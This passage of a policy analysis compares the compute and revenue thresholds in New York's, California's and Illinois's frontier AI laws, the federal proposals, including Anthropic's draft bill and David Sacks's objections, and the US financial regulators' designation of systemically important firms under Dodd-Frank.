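| Start-up with $40 million in revenue and $300 million of compute spending, $278 million of it on one model with 2 × 10^26 operations | Large developer | Frontier developer with basic duties |
| Firm with $20 billion in revenue and one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, worth $417 million | Large developer | Large frontier developer |
| The same firm with one model of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, worth $92 million at $1.10 an hour | Not covered | Large frontier developer |
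| Company that distils a rival's model using 8 × 10^24 operations, worth $11 million | Makes a frontier model but has no duties | Not covered |
| The same company after distilling ten such models, for $111 million in total | Large developer | Not covered |

The start-up gains most from the amendment. Under the December text, it would have needed a written safety protocol and could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). Under the final law, it has only the basic duties, which resemble California's, and the Attorney General cannot seek penalties from it.

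The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) does not describe either state's law as applying to small developers, but a start-up like this one has the basic duties whatever its revenue. If the start-up had spread its $300 million evenly over four models, each would have used about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, and neither version would have covered the start-up.

The profitable firm stays covered if its model was expensive to train, and becomes covered if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train but was cheap. It also becomes covered earlier, because the December text applied to a person that "has trained" a frontier model, while the final law includes one that has "initiated the training".

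A company that distilled one model had no duties under either version, so removing the clause did not affect it. The amendment released only those distillers that had spent over $100 million on distilled models. It also took smaller models out of the law when their developers had larger models that were covered.

Under the revenue test, the state doesn't have to reconstruct a market price, but a start-up like the one above can avoid the strictest duties until its sales grow. California's proposed spending test, announced eight months after New York dropped its own, is meant to prevent this.

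### Universities and companies that buy models

The revenue test makes an exemption for universities more important, since a large research university can have over $500 million in revenue without selling any AI. Under the December text, accredited colleges and universities were not large developers to the extent they were doing academic research. The final law, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts them from the whole article, but only if they are in New York and the research concerns AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a partnership that provides computing power for research in the state.

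A university in another state would therefore not be exempt if it trained a frontier model and made it available in New York. This is unlikely to matter soon, because training such a model is so expensive.

The amendment also removed a rule in the December text that if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties. The final law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a model or started to, so a buyer that only runs the model may not be one. The law requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes, but does not specify whether the change makes the buyer responsible.

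### What the new office can decide

New York gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office can make rules "to implement the provisions of this article" and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. Both Cooley and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describe this authority as broad.

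The legislature wrote the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds into the statute, and the office cannot replace them by rule or designate a model below the compute threshold. From 1 January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report, which can recommend updates to the law.

But the office can probably affect borderline cases by interpreting the definitions. It could decide by rule whether computing used to generate synthetic data counts toward the compute threshold, or whether a company that lightly modifies someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The law applies only to models with some link to New York, such as being trained or used there, and the office could explain how much of a link is enough. California has the same definitions of frontier models and developers but, as Cooley notes, no comparable rulemaking power. The same definitions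 could therefore come to cover slightly different companies in the two states.

Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

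A company that meets the definition has the duties whether or not it files, and filing by mistake does not create them. But the list will give outsiders an official record of which companies accept that the strictest rules apply to them, which neither California nor, so far, the EU has provided. The companies on the list share the office's costs, so they have a financial reason to point out a rival that is missing.

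The statute does not require the statement to include training compute or revenue, but the office can require other information and could ask for both on the form. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the law never defines.

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust has opened registration ahead of the 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. When the office made its first full-time hire in September, Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time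 hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The rulemaking clause concerns implementation and reporting, so such a requirement would probably need a new law. It would change what covered developers must do but not which developers are covered.

### Illinois

From the start, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* used California's two thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. It has no cost test or distillation clause. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

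| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| University exemption | No | Yes, in New York | No |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules for frontier developers | Yes | No | Yes |
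| First official advice on updating the law | By 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical", but one difference in wording could matter. California and New York cover a company that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Illinois covers a company that "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using that much compute, and does not mention intent. Under the Illinois wording, a company halfway through a training run could argue that it does not yet have a frontier model. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the words about initiating training with no effect.

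New York's law applies all of its requirements only to developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. The Illinois Act attaches that condition only to the disclosure statement, although Latham & Watkins describes it as applying to the whole law.

The law differs from the other two mainly in requiring an audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. If a company with a frontier model first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028, it would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and have to start annual audits from 1 April. The 90-day rule closely follows the audit clause that New York's legislators removed from their earlier draft.

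Illinois also gives federal law a larger role. In California and New York, developers can follow designated federal rules in place of the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois, they can follow designated federal rules in place of the whole Act, provided those rules also require independent audits. The state agency chooses which federal rules qualify but cannot change the definitions or designate a model.

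Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws create a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states. This makes compliance simpler, but it also means that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold in all three, and each legislature would have to change its own law to cover it.

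## The US federal dispute over a 10^25 threshold

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so the only American statutes are those of California, New York and Illinois, which all start at 10^26 operations. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would start at 10^25, the figure the EU uses for its presumption. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected that the frontier had moved far beyond that number. Anthropic then disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations.

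### Anthropic's definitions

On 10 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), the company asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a rigorous federal one. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) recommended that the federal law cover a developer only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
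- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The revenue figure would rise with inflation. The spending alternative would cover laboratories that sell little, as would the test proposed for California in November. Anthropic counts only "AI-derived" revenue, whereas California counts all revenue. That spares a large retailer that trains one model as an experiment, but it makes the test less simple, because accounts that show a company's total sales may not show how much of its advertising income comes from AI.

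Under the framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic does not specify whether the agency could change the numbers itself or only recommend changes, and it wants safeguards against "overbroad discretion". It suggests that lawmakers might later add a capability threshold, because dangerous models may eventually need less compute. The framework includes no procedure for rebutting coverage and no power to designate a model below 10^25.

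In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill does not name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that it puts the framework into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

The draft, last edited on 29 September, differs from the framework in a way that matters for small developers. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft defines frontier models and frontier developers much as California does, but with a threshold of 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. Anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer, regardless of size. The draft also has a $500 million revenue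 test, which presumably separates large frontier developers from the rest, as in California.

Developers would have to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days. A federal court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days if the Commerce Department petitioned for it. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

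Safety advocates attacked the draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. If the scope test was too narrow, it would then do more harm than it would today, because no state could cover the models it missed. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws.

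### Rival federal proposals

A House discussion draft from June, known as the GAAIA, sets a minimum revenue even for its lower tier of developers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It is a large frontier developer if that revenue was more than $500 million.

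The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has a category of "very large frontier developer". Under the bill, licensed outside reviewers would assess these companies' safety frameworks (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI published a federal blueprint eight days before Anthropic published one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's blueprint specifies how federal law should override state law in far more detail than it defines any threshold.

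### Sacks's objection

On 17 October, Sacks responded to the leaked draft by asking in a post whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of the post.

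Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's argument that the leading models are near 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold, so rules meant for them would also reach developers of much weaker models. He argued that the law would help the companies it was supposed to restrain, because rich laboratories could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small firms.

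Sacks is right that a start-up can now afford to cross the 10^25 threshold. The chip used in earlier examples performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs $14 million, and a company renting 4,000 chips would finish in 72 days. The run gets cheaper as chips improve, but the threshold is fixed. A run of 10^27 operations would cost about $1.4 billion at the same hourly rate, so a threshold at that level would exclude nearly every start-up even without a revenue test.

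But compute is only one of two conditions in Anthropic's framework, and the other would exempt most of the companies Sacks is worried about. The examples below show how the framework and the leaked draft would treat four developers. None of the four would be a frontier developer under California law, because their models are all below its 10^26 threshold.

| Developer | June framework | Leaked draft |
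|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 million in AI revenue and $40 million in AI research spending | Not covered | Frontier developer, below the revenue test |
| Laboratory with a model at 5 × 10^25, $40 million in AI revenue and $2 billion in AI research spending | Covered | Frontier developer, below the revenue test |
| Software company with a model at 2 × 10^25, $20 billion in revenue ($100 million of it from AI) and $300 million in AI research spending | Not covered | Frontier developer, above the revenue test if all revenue counts |
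| AI company with a model at 8 × 10^25 and $2 billion in AI revenue | Covered | Frontier developer, above the revenue test |

For the start-up in the first row, Sacks's objection therefore fails against the framework but has some force against the leaked draft, which would make the start-up a frontier developer. The strength of the objection depends on the lower tier's duties. If they were as light as California's basic ones, the start-up would have to publish a few facts about its model and report serious incidents. A revenue minimum like the GAAIA's would exempt it from even those duties.

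Few companies currently meet both of the framework's conditions. Chen Yuli, a journalist at the Chinese business site Huxiu, names five in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026): OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That is far from most of Silicon Valley, but Sacks said "eventually". More companies will meet both conditions as training gets cheaper and more software companies earn a large part of their revenue from AI. By then they will no longer be start-ups, but their models may be well behind the frontier.

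The draft's wording creates a more immediate problem for companies that adapt other firms' models. Like California's SB 53, it counts the compute from the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which anyone can download, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. On a literal reading, a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it might count as having trained a frontier model. The same ambiguity matters less in California because few downloadable models are likely to exceed the state's 10^26 threshold. Congress could solve the problem by counting only the modifier's own compute, or by copying the European Commission's one-third test.

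Sacks's point about competition holds best for companies just above the size condition. An outside evaluation costs much the same whether a developer has $600 million in AI revenue or $60 billion, so it takes a larger share of the smaller company's income. A developer below the size condition would gain an advantage over both. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime. A court in a product liability case does not need to know whether a model is on the frontier, but it usually acts only after someone has suffered harm.

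### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Outsiders' estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. This disclosure was Anthropic's strongest evidence for a threshold below 10^26, but it appeared in an article on another subject. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's own figures in response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories pace their work using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning.

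According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified on X that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. American state laws also count this training, so if Kaplan had meant only the main run, the models could still have exceeded the legal threshold.

The disclosure weakens Sacks's premise that frontier models are near 10^27. Some companies' largest models may be that large, but at least some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of that compute. A 10^27 threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026.

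It also fits what Anthropic disclosed earlier. In March 2025 the company told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). At $2 an hour, $30 million pays for about 2.2 × 10^25 operations on the example chip, which is above Anthropic's proposed threshold and well below California's. The company expected its future models to be much bigger, but most of those it released in 2026 stayed below 10^26.

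Anthropic did not give a total for each model, so nobody outside the company can tell which Claude models crossed 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, notes that "most" is consistent with the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, having crossed it. Nesov considers about 3 × 10^26 possible for the first Fable 5 model, but this is an outsider's guess, and Kaplan says such guesses have tended to be too high.

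Anthropic has not explained its accounting method either. Three choices could move a total across a threshold:

- **Synthetic data.** A company that leaves out the compute used to generate private training text, which the European Commission counts, will report a lower figure.
- **Larger models.** A developer can distil a large model into a smaller one and report only the smaller one's training. Nesov speculates that one of Anthropic's Opus models may owe some of its ability to the larger Mythos in this way.
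- **Number formats.** A developer that converts low-precision operations into a smaller number of high-precision ones will report less than one that counts each operation once, as the Commission requires.

### What it means for laws that start at 10^26

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, because its revenue is far above $500 million and it needs only one model above 10^26 operations to qualify. But the law's duties to publish information and report incidents concern only models above that threshold. If a Claude model were trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic could release it without publishing the risk summaries required for a larger model, and would not have to report an incident involving only that model. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic noted that it already published detailed reports on its models, so its practice may not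 change, but the law would not require it to continue for a model of this size.

The consequences are greater for a company that has no model above the threshold. Suppose a competitor matched Anthropic's efficiency and used 8 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as those Kaplan describes. If it never trained anything larger, it would not be a frontier developer under any of the three states' laws, even with $10 billion in revenue. It would not need a safety framework, and the states' incident-reporting rules would not apply to it. Anthropic's framework would cover the company because it meets both conditions.

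The disclosure is therefore good evidence that 10^26 is now too high to cover every model at the frontier, but weaker evidence that 10^25 is the right number. According to backslashN, Anthropic also said that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26. If one of them used 3 × 10^25, a developer would need only a little more than a threefold gain in efficiency to build an equivalent below 10^25, and training methods improve quickly. A lower threshold delays this problem, but it also covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. A size condition limits how many of these models are covered, but it doesn't make compute a better measure of danger.

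Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, as Sacks points out, but the lower threshold would also add duties for many of its own models. When it endorsed SB 53, the company had described 10^26 as only a starting point. If Congress adopted 10^25 without overriding state law, California might follow, because its Department of Technology must consider federal definitions in its annual advice.

### Choosing companies by name

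The White House has avoided the dispute over thresholds by dealing with particular companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

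Nobody has to count operations or calculate AI revenue to know whether the accord applies to a company. A signatory cannot escape its commitments by training a more efficient model or moving work to a subsidiary with no sales. A start-up that has not signed knows that it has no commitments, which fully answers Sacks's objection. The list can also include companies that a threshold might miss. The signatories are the five companies that Chen names plus Nvidia, which is best known for its chips.

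The list stays accurate only if someone updates it. It omits Amazon and Microsoft, which both train large models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. If a new laboratory overtook the six next year, it would have no commitments until it signed, whereas under a threshold it would acquire duties automatically. The accord is also voluntary, and a signatory that breaks its promises does not face the civil penalties that a statute can impose.

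Choosing by name also lets officials favour or punish a company. In June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models quickly, considers the action against Anthropic ad hoc and thinks it damaged American technology's reputation for reliability. Anthropic suggests, as one possible safeguard, that the regulator hold equally capable models to the same standards. It is hard to check whether the regulator does so when officials select companies without publishing their criteria.

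Congress would take some legal risk if it turned the accord's list into a statute. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish named people or companies without a trial. Courts have upheld laws that restricted named companies, including the Russian software maker Kaspersky, after finding that the purpose was security and not punishment. A law that required audits of six named companies might survive for the same reason, but each company could argue that Congress had singled it out while leaving an equally capable competitor alone. A general definition avoids most of that argument, even if only the same six companies meet it when the law takes effect.

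## Designating systemically important firms in finance

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, contains both a fixed threshold and a designation power. Banks came under stricter supervision automatically once they had $50 billion in assets. Insurers, asset managers and other non-bank companies come under it only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators, designates them individually. In the Act's first years, more than 30 banking groups were above the threshold. FSOC has designated four non-bank companies, the last in 2014, and none is still designated.

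In 2008 the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers spread panic through the financial system, and the government rescued the insurer AIG because it feared that AIG's failure would do even more damage. Congress wanted the Federal Reserve to supervise any company whose failure could do similar damage, and to make it hold more capital and more cash-like assets. Both methods serve that purpose.

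### The automatic threshold for banks

According to FSOC's *2012 Annual Report* (2012), the Federal Reserve proposed to apply most of the stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Two lighter duties, having a risk committee and running their own stress test, would apply from $10 billion. A bank could tell from its balance sheet whether the rules applied. It did not get a hearing, and regulators did not have to show that it was dangerous.

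Under the $50 billion threshold, a regional lender with $60 billion in ordinary loans counted as systemically important. Many regulators came to think the threshold was too low, but only Congress could raise it, which it did in May 2018.

| Bank's assets | 2010 Act | After the 2018 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| $50–100 billion | Stricter rules apply automatically | Mostly exempt |
| $100–250 billion | Stricter rules apply automatically | The Federal Reserve decides which rules to apply |
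| Over $250 billion | Stricter rules apply automatically | Stricter rules apply automatically |

In 2019, the Federal Reserve used its new discretion to relax the rules for most banks in the middle group, including Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The government judged the danger to other banks serious enough to guarantee all its deposits. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter approach had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Bad management also contributed, so the original threshold might not have saved the bank, but it would have applied the full rules automatically.

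### How the Council designates a company

The Council can designate only a company that is "predominantly engaged" in finance, meaning that at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities or at least 85% of its assets relate to them. It must then find that serious financial trouble at the company, or the nature, size or mix of its activities, could threaten the financial stability of the United States.

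The statute, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, lists ten factors that the Council must consider:

- leverage, meaning how much the company relies on borrowing
- exposures that do not appear on its balance sheet
- its dealings with other large financial companies
- its importance as a source of credit and liquidity
- its importance as a lender to low-income, minority and underserved communities
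- how far it manages other people's assets instead of owning them
- the nature, size and interconnectedness of its activities
- how closely other agencies already regulate it
- its financial assets
- its liabilities, especially short-term funding.

The Council can add any other "risk-related" factor it considers appropriate. Like Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the list has no weights.

To make this manageable, the Council adopted a three-stage review in 2012 that began with numbers. As the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Final Rule on Designation of Systemically Important Companies* (2012) explains, a company went on to the second stage if it had at least $50 billion in assets and also met one of five other conditions:

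- $30 billion in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the company defaults
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $20 billion in debt
- assets worth 15 times its equity
- short-term debt equal to 10% of its assets.

An insurer with $80 billion in assets and $5 billion in equity would therefore have advanced to the second stage on leverage alone. The Council estimated that fewer than 50 companies met the conditions for advancing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule*. In the second stage, officials studied those companies using mainly public and regulatory information. A company learned that it was under review only at the third stage, when it could submit evidence.

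The insurer MetLife went through the whole procedure. *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), the judgment in the company's later lawsuit, is the source for all the dates except that of the lawsuit itself.

| Step | Time limit | MetLife |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of in-depth review | Company gets at least 30 days to respond | 16 July 2013 |
| Proposed designation | Within 180 days of the Council completing its evidence | 4 September 2014 |
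| Hearing | Company requests it within 30 days, and the Council schedules it within another 30 | 3 November 2014 |
| Final designation | Within 60 days of the hearing | 18 December 2014 |
| Lawsuit | Within 30 days of the final decision | 13 January 2015 |

The review of MetLife took 17 months, during which the company met officials 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. In an emergency, the Council can skip the notice and hearing, but it must tell the company within 24 hours and offer a hearing afterwards.

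Two thirds of the Council's voting members must vote for a designation, including its chair, the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore block any designation alone. With all ten members serving, a designation needs seven votes. The Council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife. It must review every designation at least once a year, but releasing a company takes the same two-thirds majority, including the Secretary.

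The Act also lets the Council put a company's financial activities under supervision if the company has organised itself to escape the law. Under the FSOC guidance in the federal regulations, a buyer that acquires most of a designated company's assets or liabilities inherits the designation. New York's final AI law has no clear equivalent for the buyer of a frontier model.

### Four designations and four releases

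| Company | Designated | Released | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 8 July 2013 | 29 September 2017 | The Council found that AIG had become smaller and less connected to other firms |
| GE Capital | 8 July 2013 | 28 June 2016 | GE had sold much of the business |
| Prudential | 19 September 2013 | 16 October 2018 | The Council reassessed the danger |
| MetLife | 18 December 2014 | 30 March 2016 | A court cancelled the designation |

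GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can reduce risk. The company more than halved its assets and cut its short-term borrowing, and the Obama administration, which had designated it, then removed the designation. Its parent also had commercial reasons to leave finance, so designation was probably not the only cause.

Prudential's release is harder to explain by changes at the company, whose total assets had grown since 2013. By 2018 the Council had new members and gave more weight to the reasons Prudential's customers would not all withdraw their money at once. Designating the company and releasing it were both defensible on the evidence, which is a weakness of a test that depends so much on judgement.

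### The MetLife judgment

MetLife faced both methods. It once owned a small bank, so the automatic threshold applied to it. In February 2013 it sold the bank's deposits and gave up its bank holding company status. Five months later, the Council notified it of the in-depth review.

In court, MetLife first argued that it was not eligible for designation because its foreign business did not count as financial activity under the Act. More than 30% of its assets and 25% of its revenue were abroad, so on that reading it would have failed both 85% tests. Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the argument because the Act counts assets "related to" financial activities, and she thought MetLife's foreign insurers plainly qualified.

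MetLife did better with its argument about vulnerability. The Council's 2012 guidance sorted the statutory factors into six categories. The Council would use size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing a company's services to assess how much damage the company's distress could do. It would use leverage, reliance on funding the company could lose, and existing regulation to assess how likely that distress was. But when the Council designated MetLife, it used all six to assess the damage and refused to assess the likelihood. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but Collyer found that the Council had changed its policy while insisting that it had not.

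The Council had also promised to look for harm severe enough to cause "significant damage on the broader economy". Instead it added up what other firms could lose and assumed the losses would be severe enough. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The Council noted, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security and "could sustain losses", but not how much they would lose or which of them would then be in trouble. It also declined to subtract $48.7 billion in collateral, which creditors could keep if MetLife did not pay.

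Her last ground was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, arguing that the Act did not require it to. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision which held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must take cost into account. Dodd-Frank also uses "appropriate", but only for "risk-related" factors. She thought cost could be one, because billions of dollars in new expenses might make MetLife more likely to fail. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* argues that this is obvious, because an agency that ignores costs cannot know whether it is doing more harm than good.

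The cost ruling is the most debatable part of the judgment, because it derives a duty to weigh the burden on a company from a list of reasons why that company might be dangerous. It also has the widest effect, because the Council would have to consider cost in every future case, whereas it could have corrected its other two errors by explaining itself better.

Critics thought Collyer had been too demanding. Congress had told courts to ask only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Law professors had argued in the *MetLife v FSOC AMICUS Brief of 15 LawProfs* (2015) that MetLife's designation easily passed this deferential test. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew also criticised the decision. Hal Scott of Harvard Law School replied in The Washington Times (2016) that the Council, not the court, had created the requirement to assess vulnerability, and that agencies would be unpredictable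 if they could disregard their own rules. Scott is persuasive about the guidance, but his argument does not settle whether the Act requires the Council to consider cost.

No higher court resolved the disagreement, so Collyer's reasoning remains that of a single trial judge. The government appealed in April 2016, but President Trump took office before the appeal court ruled and ordered a review of the designation process. In January 2018 the government and MetLife jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal, and the case ended because the government no longer wanted to defend the designation.

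### How the guidance changes with administrations

The statutory test for designating a non-bank company has stayed the same since 2010, but the Council has repeatedly changed how it interprets the test.

| | 2012 (Obama) | 2019 (Trump) | 2023 (Biden) | March 2026 proposal (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to regulate the risky activity before designating a company | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weigh costs and benefits | No | Yes | No | Yes |
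| Assess how likely the company is to get into distress | Yes on paper, but the Council refused to for MetLife | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy |

The 2019 guidance also dropped the numerical screen, so companies lost the only part of the process they could calculate themselves. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) did not restore the screen. The Council adopted that guidance unanimously, according to JD Supra, and the next administration set out to reverse it less than three years later.

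Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) describes the latest proposal as largely a return to the framework of the first Trump administration. The proposal would also add a step in which FSOC tells a company or its existing regulator what they could do to remove the threat, and generally expects them to do it within 180 days (FSOC, 2026). FSOC acknowledges that its approach might delay action in cases where designation would work better. It estimates the total paperwork at 20 hours a year, for one company, whereas its 2012 estimate was 1,000 hours.

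Replacing the guidance takes time because the Council committed in 2019 to consulting the public first. Staff presented possible revisions on 11 December 2025, according to regreport.info's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025). Members were still working on a final version at the Council's July meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory* (2026) does not mention a final version in its account of the September meeting.

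Guidance that made designation easier has not led to more designations. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO), found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. Officials said this was because the Council had not selected any company for designation. The period includes more than three years of the Biden administration. The stricter 2019 guidance was in force for most of that time, but the administration did not designate any company after replacing it either. The members' willingness to use the power seems to matter at least as much as the written test.

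### The score for global banks

International regulators use a method that falls between the two in Dodd-Frank. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for banks, scores each of the world's largest banks on how much its failure would damage the financial system. The score has five equally weighted categories: size, links with other banks, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. Each category has one or more indicators, such as the value of the payments a bank handles. For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for all the banks in its sample.

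Suppose a bank accounts for 3% of the total for size, 4% for links, 2% for services, 2.5% for complexity and 1.5% for cross-border business. Its average share is 2.6%, which the committee expresses as 260 points. A bank with at least 130 points is a global systemically important bank. The committee sorts these banks into buckets 100 points wide, and banks in higher buckets must hold more capital. This bank is in the second bucket, from 230 to 329 points, so it must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-adjusted assets.

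The standard lets supervisors depart from the score only in exceptional cases, for example to add a bank that scores below 130 points, and they must document their reasons for review by other countries. Judgement is therefore the exception, whereas the Council relies on it in every case. The buckets also limit the effect of a small change in score, since moving up one bucket usually adds only half a percentage point to a bank's capital requirement.

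Because the score is relative, it adjusts as banks grow. If the sample totals rose by 20% and this bank's figures stayed the same, its score would fall to 217 and it would move down a bucket. But if every bank doubled its risky business, no score would change. A similar score for AI developers would show which developers were ahead, but not whether the whole field had become more dangerous.

### What carries over to AI

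Size is a better measure of danger in finance than in AI. A bank's size adds to the harm if it fails, because more people and firms lose money. Training compute has no such direct link to harm, so the power to correct a fixed threshold by designation is more necessary in AI.

AI regulators would have less evidence to support a designation than financial regulators do. Banks and insurers publish audited balance sheets and report regularly to supervisors, so the Financial Stability Oversight Council could calculate its screening numbers before it contacted a company. Financial regulators also have records of past failures, and market prices that indicate how likely a company is to default. AI developers rarely publish their training compute, and nobody has a record of catastrophic losses from AI that could be used to estimate future ones. Even with better data, the Council failed to convince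 a court that it had shown how MetLife's distress would damage the economy.

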